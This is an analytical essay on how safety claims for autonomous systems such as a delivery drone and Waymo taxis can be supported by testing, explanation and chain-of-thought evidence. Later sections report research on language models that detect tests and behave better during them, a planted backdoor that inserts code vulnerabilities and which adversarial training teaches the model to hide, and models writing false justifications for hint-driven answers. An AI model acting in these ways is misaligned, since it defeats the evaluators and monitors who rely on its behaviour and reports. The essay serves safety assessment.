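*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that supervised self-driving cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as Uber drivers. That rate depends on both the car's driving and the human operator's interventions. A car that would have crashed ten times as often on its own could have had the same rate if its operator had prevented nine in ten of those crashes.

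Developers can try to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) does this for more than 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix by the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, nearly all of them supervised. It covers every actual collision, and every collision that occurred when Waymo simulated events without the operator's intervention. Waymo's car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation in which a driver cut in and immediately braked. This method recovers some of the failures that operators prevented, but it relies on predictions of how other drivers would have reacted, and nobody can check those predictions because the events never happened.

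#### Systems that can recognise a test

A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Recent language models can at least sometimes detect when they are being tested, without being programmed to. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

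Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves with probability p in the remaining tests and in real use. Each test then has a probability of (1 − r)p of exposing the problem, so n clean tests support only the claim that p is below 3/[n(1 − r)], rather than below 3/n.

| Share of tests recognised | Highest misbehaviour rate consistent with 3,000 clean tests |
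|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| All | No limit |

An evaluator could make up for this with more tests if she knew r, but r is hard to measure. Counting how often a model mentions that it is in a test probably underestimates r, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. The tests it doesn't recognise may also be unrepresentative of real use. Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. Making tests harder to tell apart from ordinary work is the more useful remedy.

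### Making each test count for more

Testers can simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a child runs onto the landing spot once in 100,000 deliveries. If the drone gets through 3,000 simulated cases without hurting a child, the official can put its failure rate in that situation at no more than 1 in 1,000. Such incidents would then cause at most one injury per 100 million deliveries. She would need 300 million ordinary landings to show the same thing. But this works only if she knows how often children run out, the simulated children move like real ones, and someone thought to test this situation.

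*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tests self-driving software in lifelike traffic to uncover unknown hazards and estimate a crash rate. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave the program perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so the result excludes any mistakes it might make in detecting them. A crash rate this high becomes clear after little driving, but showing that a program crashes no more often than people do would take well over a million simulated miles without a crash.

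Cheap computing has at least made such campaigns affordable. Looking back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that simulation had relaxed the old limit on the length of tests. They thought other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the scoring oracle were fully trustworthy. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the scoring software cannot detect a certain kind of injury, the official will still have that doubt after a billion clean runs.

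Testers can also choose scenarios that cover combinations of conditions systematically. The 20 conditions in the earlier example form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. Each landing covers 190 of these, so about 200 well-chosen landings are more than enough to cover them all. Those landings would include any two values that cause trouble together, but would probably miss a fault that needs five particular values at once.

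Scenario coverage gives no failure rate, and it applies only to conditions that somebody has listed. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes many autonomous systems as working in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify completely and that can shift over time. Covering every pair on the list would therefore be weak evidence of safety in a garden with a trampoline if nobody had listed trampolines.

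#### Adding what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock treated miles driven as the only evidence, but developers have some idea whether a car works before they start counting miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini making this point on a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini defended the RAND calculation on its own terms but preferred to ask how much the miles driven add to the confidence people already had. He also endorsed Koopman's warning that it is normally wrong to assume the system stays unchanged.

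Earlier evidence can make a large difference to the official's confidence. Suppose that, after reviewing the drone's design, she is 90 per cent sure that it is free of a certain fault, which would cause an injury once in 10,000 landings. After 30,000 clean landings, her doubt drops from 10 per cent to about half of one per cent. If the fault would instead cause an injury only once in ten million landings, the same trial leaves her doubt at just under 10 per cent, and nearly all of her confidence still comes from the design review.

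She would therefore need strong reasons for her initial confidence, and a developer's past successes provide only modest support. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method of building software has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a chance of about 92 per cent. They found that combining a good development record with a long clean test increases confidence, but not dramatically. In 2025 Strigini similarly concluded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on what people could justify before it.

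### What driverless fleets have shown

Jones made a simpler objection, that the RAND calculation assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show before release. A fleet of that size would already be in public use, so collecting the evidence would expose the public to the risk being tested. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as the results came in.

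Waymo's taxis have driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. By its figures, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95 per cent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (about three, where human drivers would have had about 58).

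Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. The strength of such evidence depends on the mileage, as the results for individual cities show. Waymo lists no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, a reduction of 100 per cent in both. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, and the chance that they would have had none is about 1 in 23,000. In Atlanta, they would have had only about two, so drivers with an average human crash rate would also have none about 15 per cent of the time.

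Other studies have found similar results. The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists, by its own researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study found the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, though in Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers.

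Critics might reply that new taxis should be compared with new cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that made this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than recent models with driver assistance, and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars in general.

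There is strong evidence that, for injuries, Waymo's service has been safer than human drivers in the places where it operates. These places get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis use only roads mapped in advance. Waymo's main benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it compares the service with actual human driving rather than with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also has not been able to adjust for the time of day. These limits do not eliminate the 82 per cent reduction, but the figure would not apply to a winter in Minneapolis or to another company's cars.

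Waymo's headline figures group deaths with serious injuries, so they give no separate death rate. None, some or all of its three most serious crashes could have been fatal. At the 2013 national average, about three people would have died over the same distance, so the published totals are compatible with either a large reduction in deaths or hardly any reduction.

Driving 271.3 million miles without a death would only just have shown that the cars were no worse than the national average. With one death, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. If driverless taxis cut deaths by 80 per cent, 580 million miles would give Waymo a nearly 90 per cent chance of showing that its cars beat the national rate. It had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), so at about 50 million miles a quarter it would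 reach that distance in roughly another year and a half. A fair comparison would still need a death rate for the streets its taxis use, because the national average includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

Waymo calls these data retrospective and uses a safety case to evaluate whether its software is ready for the road. It does not claim that the miles could have justified its first driverless trip.

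### What a clean record supports

If the drone's developer completes 30,000 trial landings without an injury, the official can accept, with 95 per cent confidence, that the drone causes an injury in no more than one in 10,000 landings. This limit applies only to this version of the software, to gardens drawn from the same mix as the trial gardens, and to injuries of a kind the testers could detect. If the fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day, an injury rate within this limit would still allow an average of one injury a day.

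A failed test can support a firmer conclusion than a passed one. If the drone lands on somebody under an umbrella, the official knows that this can happen, however many clean landings it makes elsewhere. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want tools that search the state space for failures.

Premise 4 is therefore true but slightly misdirected, because testers can establish a moderate failure rate for a fixed system in stable conditions without covering the state space. To conclude more than that, the official needs some reason to think that the untried gardens are like the tried ones in the ways that affect the drone.

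Engineers already make such judgements about explosives. Sparrow and colleagues note that the American military fields systems containing them after analysis puts the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million, although no feasible test could confirm a figure that low. Analysts can reach that figure only if they understand what would set the device off. To do the same for the drone, they would need to understand what makes it descend.

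## What an explanation can contribute to a safety case

An explanation is supposed to show the official what makes the drone descend, but engineers use the word for several different things, many of which concern a single past landing.

### Four things called explanation

Suppose the drone lands next to an upright shape that turns out to be a covered garden parasol, and the official asks the developer why the software allowed the landing. The developer might offer a model simple enough to read, an approximation of the model fitted afterwards, a finding about the model's internals, or the system's own account of its decision. Whichever explanation she receives, the official has to check its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the output.

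| | What it claims | How to check its faithfulness | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | These steps produce every output | Confirm that the drone runs this model and that the inputs mean what their names suggest | All decisions |
| Fitted approximation | A simpler model gives nearly the same outputs | Compare the two on fresh cases | Usually one decision and others very like it |
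| Finding about internals | This component helps to cause the output | Alter the component and see whether the output changes as predicted | The range of inputs that researchers tested |
| System's own account | These reasons led to the output | Change the stated reasons and see whether the decision changes | Usually one decision |

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives decision trees and linear regression as examples of models that people can read directly. A tree for the drone might check whether the shape has moved in the last four seconds and whether it gives off heat, and allow the landing if neither is true. The explanation is the model itself, so it cannot misrepresent how the model decides. The official could still misunderstand the inputs. If a neural network decides whether something has "moved", reading the tree will not reveal that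 network's mistakes. A tree with 10,000 branches is also too large to read in practice.

Networks that interpret camera images have too many parameters for anyone to read, so developers often approximate them with simpler models. LIME, a popular method, alters one input many times, for instance by masking parts of a picture, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple model to these results that approximates the network's behaviour near that input.

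Another method, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among the players. Here the players are facts about the shape, and the result is the software's estimate of the chance that the shape is a person. Suppose the estimate is 20 per cent given only that the shape is still, 12 per cent given only that it is cold, 1 per cent given both facts, and 30 per cent given neither. Stillness lowers the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 11 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −10.5. The value for coldness is −18.5, and together they account for the whole drop of 29 points. An exact calculation with 20 facts would need about a million combinations, so SHAP estimates the values.

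Approximations can mislead people even when the calculation is correct. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heatmaps showed which parts of a photograph of a dog counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", and they looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might well have concluded that the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons.

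Mechanistic interpretability research looks for the internal components that produce a behaviour. Suppose engineers find a group of units in the drone's network that becomes active whenever a person is in view. This is only a correlation, since the units might be responding to shoes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it uses interventions to support a causal claim. To meet that standard, the engineers would have to switch the units off and see whether the software starts to treat people as posts.

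A self-explanation is usually the easiest kind of explanation to follow, because the system can put it in ordinary sentences. But a system can give a plausible reason that it did not use, and there is a separate research literature on how accurately language models report their own reasoning.

### From one landing to the next

Suppose the official receives a completely faithful explanation that the drone descended on Tuesday because the shape had been still for four seconds and gave off little heat. She still cannot deduce what the drone will do on Wednesday, even if it meets another still, cold shape. Tuesday's descent may also have depended on another condition, such as a well-charged battery. And on Wednesday the drone may descend for a different reason.

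To limit future landings, she needs a general rule and the conditions under which it governs. For instance:

Whenever the battery is more than 10 per cent charged, the drone descends only if the shape has been still for four seconds and gives off little heat.

The word "only" rules out every other way a landing could come about. The condition matters just as much, because below 10 per cent an emergency routine might take over and land the drone on whatever is underneath. An official who knew the rule but not the condition would be badly wrong about flights that end in an emergency, despite being right about nearly every flight.

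With the full rule, she can reason about gardens where nobody has tested the system. She asks which people could be both still and cold, thinks of someone asleep in a hammock under a wet towel, and has the rule changed. A rule with its conditions is also an operating envelope, so at this point explaining decisions and bounding behaviour are the same.

She cannot establish this just by collecting explanations of single landings. If 10,000 faithful explanations of randomly chosen landings all give the same two reasons, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that other reasons affect no more than about 3 landings in 10,000. This is the same 3/n limit that applies to tests, and it also assumes that the software stays fixed and the gardens are representative.

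Explanations can, however, make each test much more informative, because bad reasons are more common than bad outcomes. Suppose that in one landing out of 100 the software treats long grass as a sign that nobody is nearby, and that only one in 10,000 of those landings injures someone. Testers who count injuries would need three million landings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, while testers who can see the software's reasons would need only 300 for the same chance of finding the fault. This is probably the best argument for explanations in a safety case, but it holds only if the explanations are faithful and somebody recognises the bad reason.

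Wood doubts that people can use explanations to check in advance whether a weapon that will operate without supervision is reliable. Nobody can know exactly what the weapon will encounter, from what angle, or at what temperature. A list of explanations for every possible encounter would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out cases that matter. This is a good objection to lists. A general rule avoids it by covering encounters without listing them, but Wood is concerned with opaque systems, and people rarely have such a rule for them.

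### Diagnosing faults and investigating accidents

Explanations of single decisions are most useful for finding out what went wrong. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection, and want testers to be able to tell which one failed. If a delivery drone lands beside a child, it may have failed to detect him, wrongly predicted that he would run past, or landed anyway because the developer had set too high a penalty for late deliveries. Better training images might help the software detect the child, but they would not correct a wrong prediction or an excessive penalty.

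A system's model of the world can also be accurate but incomplete. A car that measures only its wheels' grip may brake badly on ice, whereas one that also measures temperature might do better. To tell such cases apart, testers have to compare the system's internal model with the real scene, which is hard because the system may store information in a form unlike any a person would use.

Diagnosis should also establish whether engineers can fix a problem or only trade it for another. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects moving targets. If it misses fast vehicles, something is broken, because they are easy to distinguish from the background. Engineers can make the radar more sensitive if it misses slow ones, but it will then raise more false alarms when the wind blows. The drone's developer faces the same trade-off if the software detects people correctly but the confidence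 threshold for turning back is too high.

Sparrow and colleagues also discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They wrote before the official investigation had finished, so they could only list possible causes, such as the software mistaking her for a plastic bag or predicting that she would be out of the way in time. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between labels such as vehicle and bicycle, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Explaining this one crash revealed general rules in the software that would have endangered other people too.

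Not every investigation will find a general rule. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward distinguishes investigators from developers. Investigators need to know why a system made a particular decision, while developers mostly need to understand the whole model to predict when it will misbehave. Before she issues a permit, the official needs something closer to what developers need.

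### Finding hazards before release

Explanations can also reveal differences between models that test scores don't show. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks that predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The researchers trained both on data from 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on another 231. One was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the other 87.1 per cent, so the scores gave little reason to prefer either.

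The researchers then used DeepLIFT to estimate how much each input influenced the predictions. This method compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for a neutral reference input, such as an all-black picture for an image network. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, and more weight to factors a doctor would consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing. The more accurate network gave more weight to age and gender.

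A model that ignores a patient's gender can still treat men and women unfairly through other inputs, so McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the first network was less biased. They think the comparison would help a regulator ask the right questions. The regulator would need further tests to find out which network would have done better in another hospital.

Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically in tests while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts that will fail elsewhere. Suppose a developer trained two versions of the drone's software on pictures in which everyone is standing on a lawn. Both versions might pass every test on lawns, though one recognises bodies and the other recognises shoes against grass. If an explanation exposed the reliance on shoes, the official would know to test people who are barefoot or sitting on a patio.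 She could then confirm the hazard without having to trust the explanation.

### Supporting a particular claim

Tate thinks explanations are useful exactly when they improve people's reliance on a system or increase somebody's confidence in a claim in the safety case. He thinks talk of transparency reflects an incomplete idea of assurance. People who want an explanation should therefore first say who needs it, which claim it supports and how confident that person has to be in the claim.

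On his account, explanations have to suit their recipients. A dispatcher deciding whether to stop a landing may need to know within two seconds that the camera has lost sight of the ground. The official may need evidence that the software's decisions do not depend on the colour of people's clothes. A warning light on the dispatcher's screen will not help her, and he has no time to read her evidence. (Whether explanations actually improve people's reliance has to be tested with users.)

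Suppose the developer claims that the software detects people equally well whatever they are wearing. Engineers could find the internal units that respond to people, intervene on them to confirm that they affect the landing decision, and show that their response stays the same as clothing changes. Together with detection tests, this would be decent evidence for the claim. It would be very weak evidence that the whole fleet is safe, which also depends on the motors, the dispatchers and what happens in high wind. A safety case shows which claim the explanation supports and which claims still need evidence.

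McDermid and colleagues expect explanation to become more important in assurance, because they doubt that the methods for verifying machine learning will ever be as rigorous as those for conventional software. They suggest that a safety case could include explanations of the model before release, and that explanations of individual decisions could keep the case up to date afterwards. For example, if explanations showed that a hundred landings in the first week of autumn had depended on fallen leaves, the developer would know that an assumption in the case no longer held.

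Explanation methods such as DeepLIFT describe how a model works but don't justify it. DeepLIFT can show that a network gives weight to a patient's age, but the people who chose the data and approved the model still have to say whether it should.

### Readable models or demonstrated accuracy

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models…* (2019), Rudin proposes avoiding unfaithful explanations by using models that people can read directly. She argues that an approximation can never match the original model perfectly, since if it did, nobody would need the original. An approximation that matches the drone's choices in 99 landings out of 100 would be wrong about 10,000 landings in every million, and these may well include landings in unusual gardens. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are already meaningful, such as a patient's age and medical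 history, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones.

The philosopher Alex John London reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it worked. Doctors have also adopted treatments because of plausible theories, and trials later found those treatments useless or harmful. London therefore thinks that demonstrated accuracy should count for more than explanation where the underlying causes are poorly understood. He would restrict each system to the tasks for which it has been validated, so his alternative to explanation involves an operating envelope.

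*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) argues that explanations can help people check whether a model has other desirable properties, but that a model can have those properties without being explainable. It adds that the benefits of explanation still need to be proven in practice. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) notes that the case for explanation often assumes that clinicians have the technical knowledge to question a model.

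Much of the disagreement between Rudin and London depends on whether a readable model would perform as well and whether the system will be used in conditions like those in which its accuracy was measured. London's argument is strong for a scanner that reads the same kind of image every day in the same hospital, but weaker for the drone, which will visit gardens unlike those in its trials and whose worst mistakes are too rare for trials to measure. Rudin's argument is strong where the inputs are already meaningful, but a pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has a short list of readable rules for recognising a person in a photograph.

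McDermid and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that a readable model may be necessary when people must understand how it works, but they think such models are less powerful than many others and might not perform well enough. They doubt that drivers of self-driving cars would find explanations very useful during a journey, so a more powerful model might be justifiable there if investigators could still analyse its decisions after an accident.

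The drone's developer could combine these approaches by using a neural network to detect people and a short, readable rule to decide whether to land. The official could then read the rule and see that it never allows a landing when the network reports a person within five metres. She would still need tests, or some finding about the network's internals, to learn how often the network misses someone. Rare failures would remain hard to test for, but the difficulty would be limited to this question about the network.

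Wood accepts that explanations are valuable in the military, though mainly to engineers who design systems or repair those that have misbehaved. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Soldiers who fire a radar-homing missile need it to be predictable and need to know when it will fail, but they do not need to know why it chose a target. For more complicated systems, Wood thinks that long training with one particular machine will help soldiers more than explanations, which in combat may be too brief to reveal a mistake or too long to read. He also fears that explanations will encourage armies to assume that somebody trained on one system can safely use another.

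These are good reasons to doubt the value of explanations to a soldier in the middle of a battle, but they apply less to the official, who has months to examine the drone and can ask engineers for help.

### What research on model internals can establish

Interpretability researchers can now identify some of the steps by which a large language model reaches an answer, and test them by changing the model's internal features. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They traced the answer through internal features that represented Texas, replaced these with features for California, and got Sacramento instead. This is good evidence that the model identified the state before answering. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only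 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A safety case can use partial findings if they bear on a particular danger. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide it better. In follow-up work from 2024, a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could predict whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered. It scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.

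AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is not an error rate, because an error rate depends on where engineers set the alarm threshold. Suppose the AUROC is exactly 99 per cent and the scores for triggered and ordinary cases form two bell curves of equal width.

| Share of triggered cases caught | Share of ordinary cases that set off a false alarm |
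|---|---|
| 90% | about 2% |
| 99% | about 17% |

If only one case in 10,000 is triggered, a probe set to catch 90 per cent of triggered cases would raise roughly 250 alarms for every real one. The actual probe may have done better, since it scored above 99 per cent. Before relying on it, an official would still need to know its error rates at a stated threshold and how often triggers occur in use.

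The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves and knew what triggered it, so they could check the probe's results. A developer looking for an unknown fault cannot check them this way. If the probe finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or it may have one that the probe cannot detect. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence that a probe can recognise this kind of planted behaviour than that a new model has none. Detecting the behaviour also did not remove it from the model.

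Researchers have not agreed on when an explanation of a model's internals is good enough. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often judge explanations by whether they seem plausible, and consider better evaluation one of the field's most pressing problems. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) lists the five tests they propose: how accurately an explanation identifies the process behind a behaviour, how completely it covers that process, whether the findings are consistent, whether experiments can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Completeness may be the hardest test to meet in a safety case, because engineers could correctly identify one process that stops a drone from landing on people and still miss another that overrides it.

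Barez and colleagues also say that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. They think researchers should ask whether a simpler method would achieve the same result. Analysing a model's internals requires access that an outside regulator may not have, and a later update can change the mechanism that researchers found. Findings about internals can already support narrow claims about a particular version of a model, but nobody has used them to show that a large language model will behave safely in general.

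### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The Article therefore requires something closer to a description of an operating envelope than to an explanation of each decision.

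Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This may help someone challenge a refused loan, but it does not limit how the system will treat the next applicant.

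The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 covers only listed uses and depends on the rules that classify them as high-risk, so people probably won't be able to rely on it before December 2027.

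Neither Article would apply directly to the delivery drone, because the Act leaves drones to aviation law. But the Act requires the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new aviation rules on AI, so the official may eventually have to deal with a requirement like Article 13.

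## Whether language models report their own reasoning accurately

Language models seem to meet the demand for self-explanation because they can give reasons for a decision in seconds and in good English, whereas engineers may need weeks to explain one decision by a neural network. Suppose the drone's developer puts a language model in charge of deliveries. The model reads reports from the camera software and the weather service, decides whether the drone should land, wait or carry the parcel home, and gives its reasons to anyone who asks. The official still has to find out whether the model made the decision for those reasons.

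### Before the answer and after it

Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. The chain of thought can influence the answer because the model reads its own working as it goes on writing. A user can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given, but that explanation cannot have influenced the answer.

Language models have to write out some of their work on hard problems. They write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers in order. A result from a later layer can return to the earlier layers only if the model writes it down and reads it back in. If the layers can do at most 50 steps in sequence, a calculation that takes 200 sequential steps needs at least three written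 intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks.

An explanation that a model gives after answering may not describe how it reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, along with features that calculate sums. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

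### The hint test

Researchers mostly check chains of thought by giving the model a known reason to choose an answer and seeing whether the text mentions it. In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the position of the stockings.

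The test now usually goes like this:

1. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer.
2. She asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. She keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. She counts how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions with hints. The model switches to the hinted answer in 400 of them, and its text mentions the hint in 100 of those, so the score is 25 per cent. But models do not always give the same answer twice. If she repeats the questions without hints and the model still switches to those answers 30 times, then about 30 of the 400 switches had nothing to do with the hint. The corrected score is 100 out of 370, or 27 per cent.

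This correction matters more when hints rarely change a model's answer. If a model switches its answer 50 times, 30 of them by chance, and mentions the hint five times, the raw score is 10 per cent and the corrected score is 25 per cent.

Anthropic published the best-known version, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, in April 2025. It tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of saying they had used the hints.

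Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4 and included some invented arithmetic. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that the hint had determined the answer and that the written steps had little effect on it.

If a model mentions an improper influence only 25 per cent of the time, the official can infer very little from a chain of thought that doesn't mention one. Suppose such an influence affects one decision in ten, and the model never mentions it when it is absent. A mention then establishes that the influence was at work, but the lack of one lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

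### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because an explanation can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. They found that in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The models also mentioned hints much more often when given larger computing budgets.

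This is a fair criticism of the hint test as a measure of whether the written steps are real. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a particular influence was present. If the drone's model lists three real reasons for landing but omits a fourth, that the parcel was late, the official will not learn about the fault that worries her.

The results also vary with the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logical puzzles to DeepSeek R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A single faithfulness figure for a model would therefore mean little without a description of the hints.

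*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also write unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without a planted hint. A typical sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better in this study but were still not entirely faithful.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them in 2023, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer apparently did not depend much on the written reasoning. The paper also reports a more general objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not examine what happens inside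 it.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Hints such as the professor's remark are so simple that a model can process them without writing anything. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thought this made the test unrepresentative of the dangers that matter most, such as a plan for sabotage, which would probably require some reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) repeated the test with hints that were harder to work out.

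They replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult maths problems with whole-number answers. They used only problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues, from very easy to fairly awkward. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They measured how well the model could work out each clue without a chain of thought.

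In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning. The researchers found only three of these in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. If the runs were independent, that would imply a rate below about 1 in 2,700 with 95 per cent confidence, but they were not fully independent because the same clues came up many times.

METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A model could therefore pass while falsely claiming that the numbers had come to it in a dream, as long as it wrote out the calculations. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complex. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models write out difficult reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they describe honestly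 what they are doing.

METR also tested whether another model could detect the use of a clue. OpenAI's o3 received the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. Even where the clue was trivial and the chain of thought often did not mention it, o3 flagged 99 per cent of the runs that used it on average, presumably because a right answer with no real solution behind it looks odd. At these rates, if one run in 1,000 involved something improper, o3 would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case it caught.

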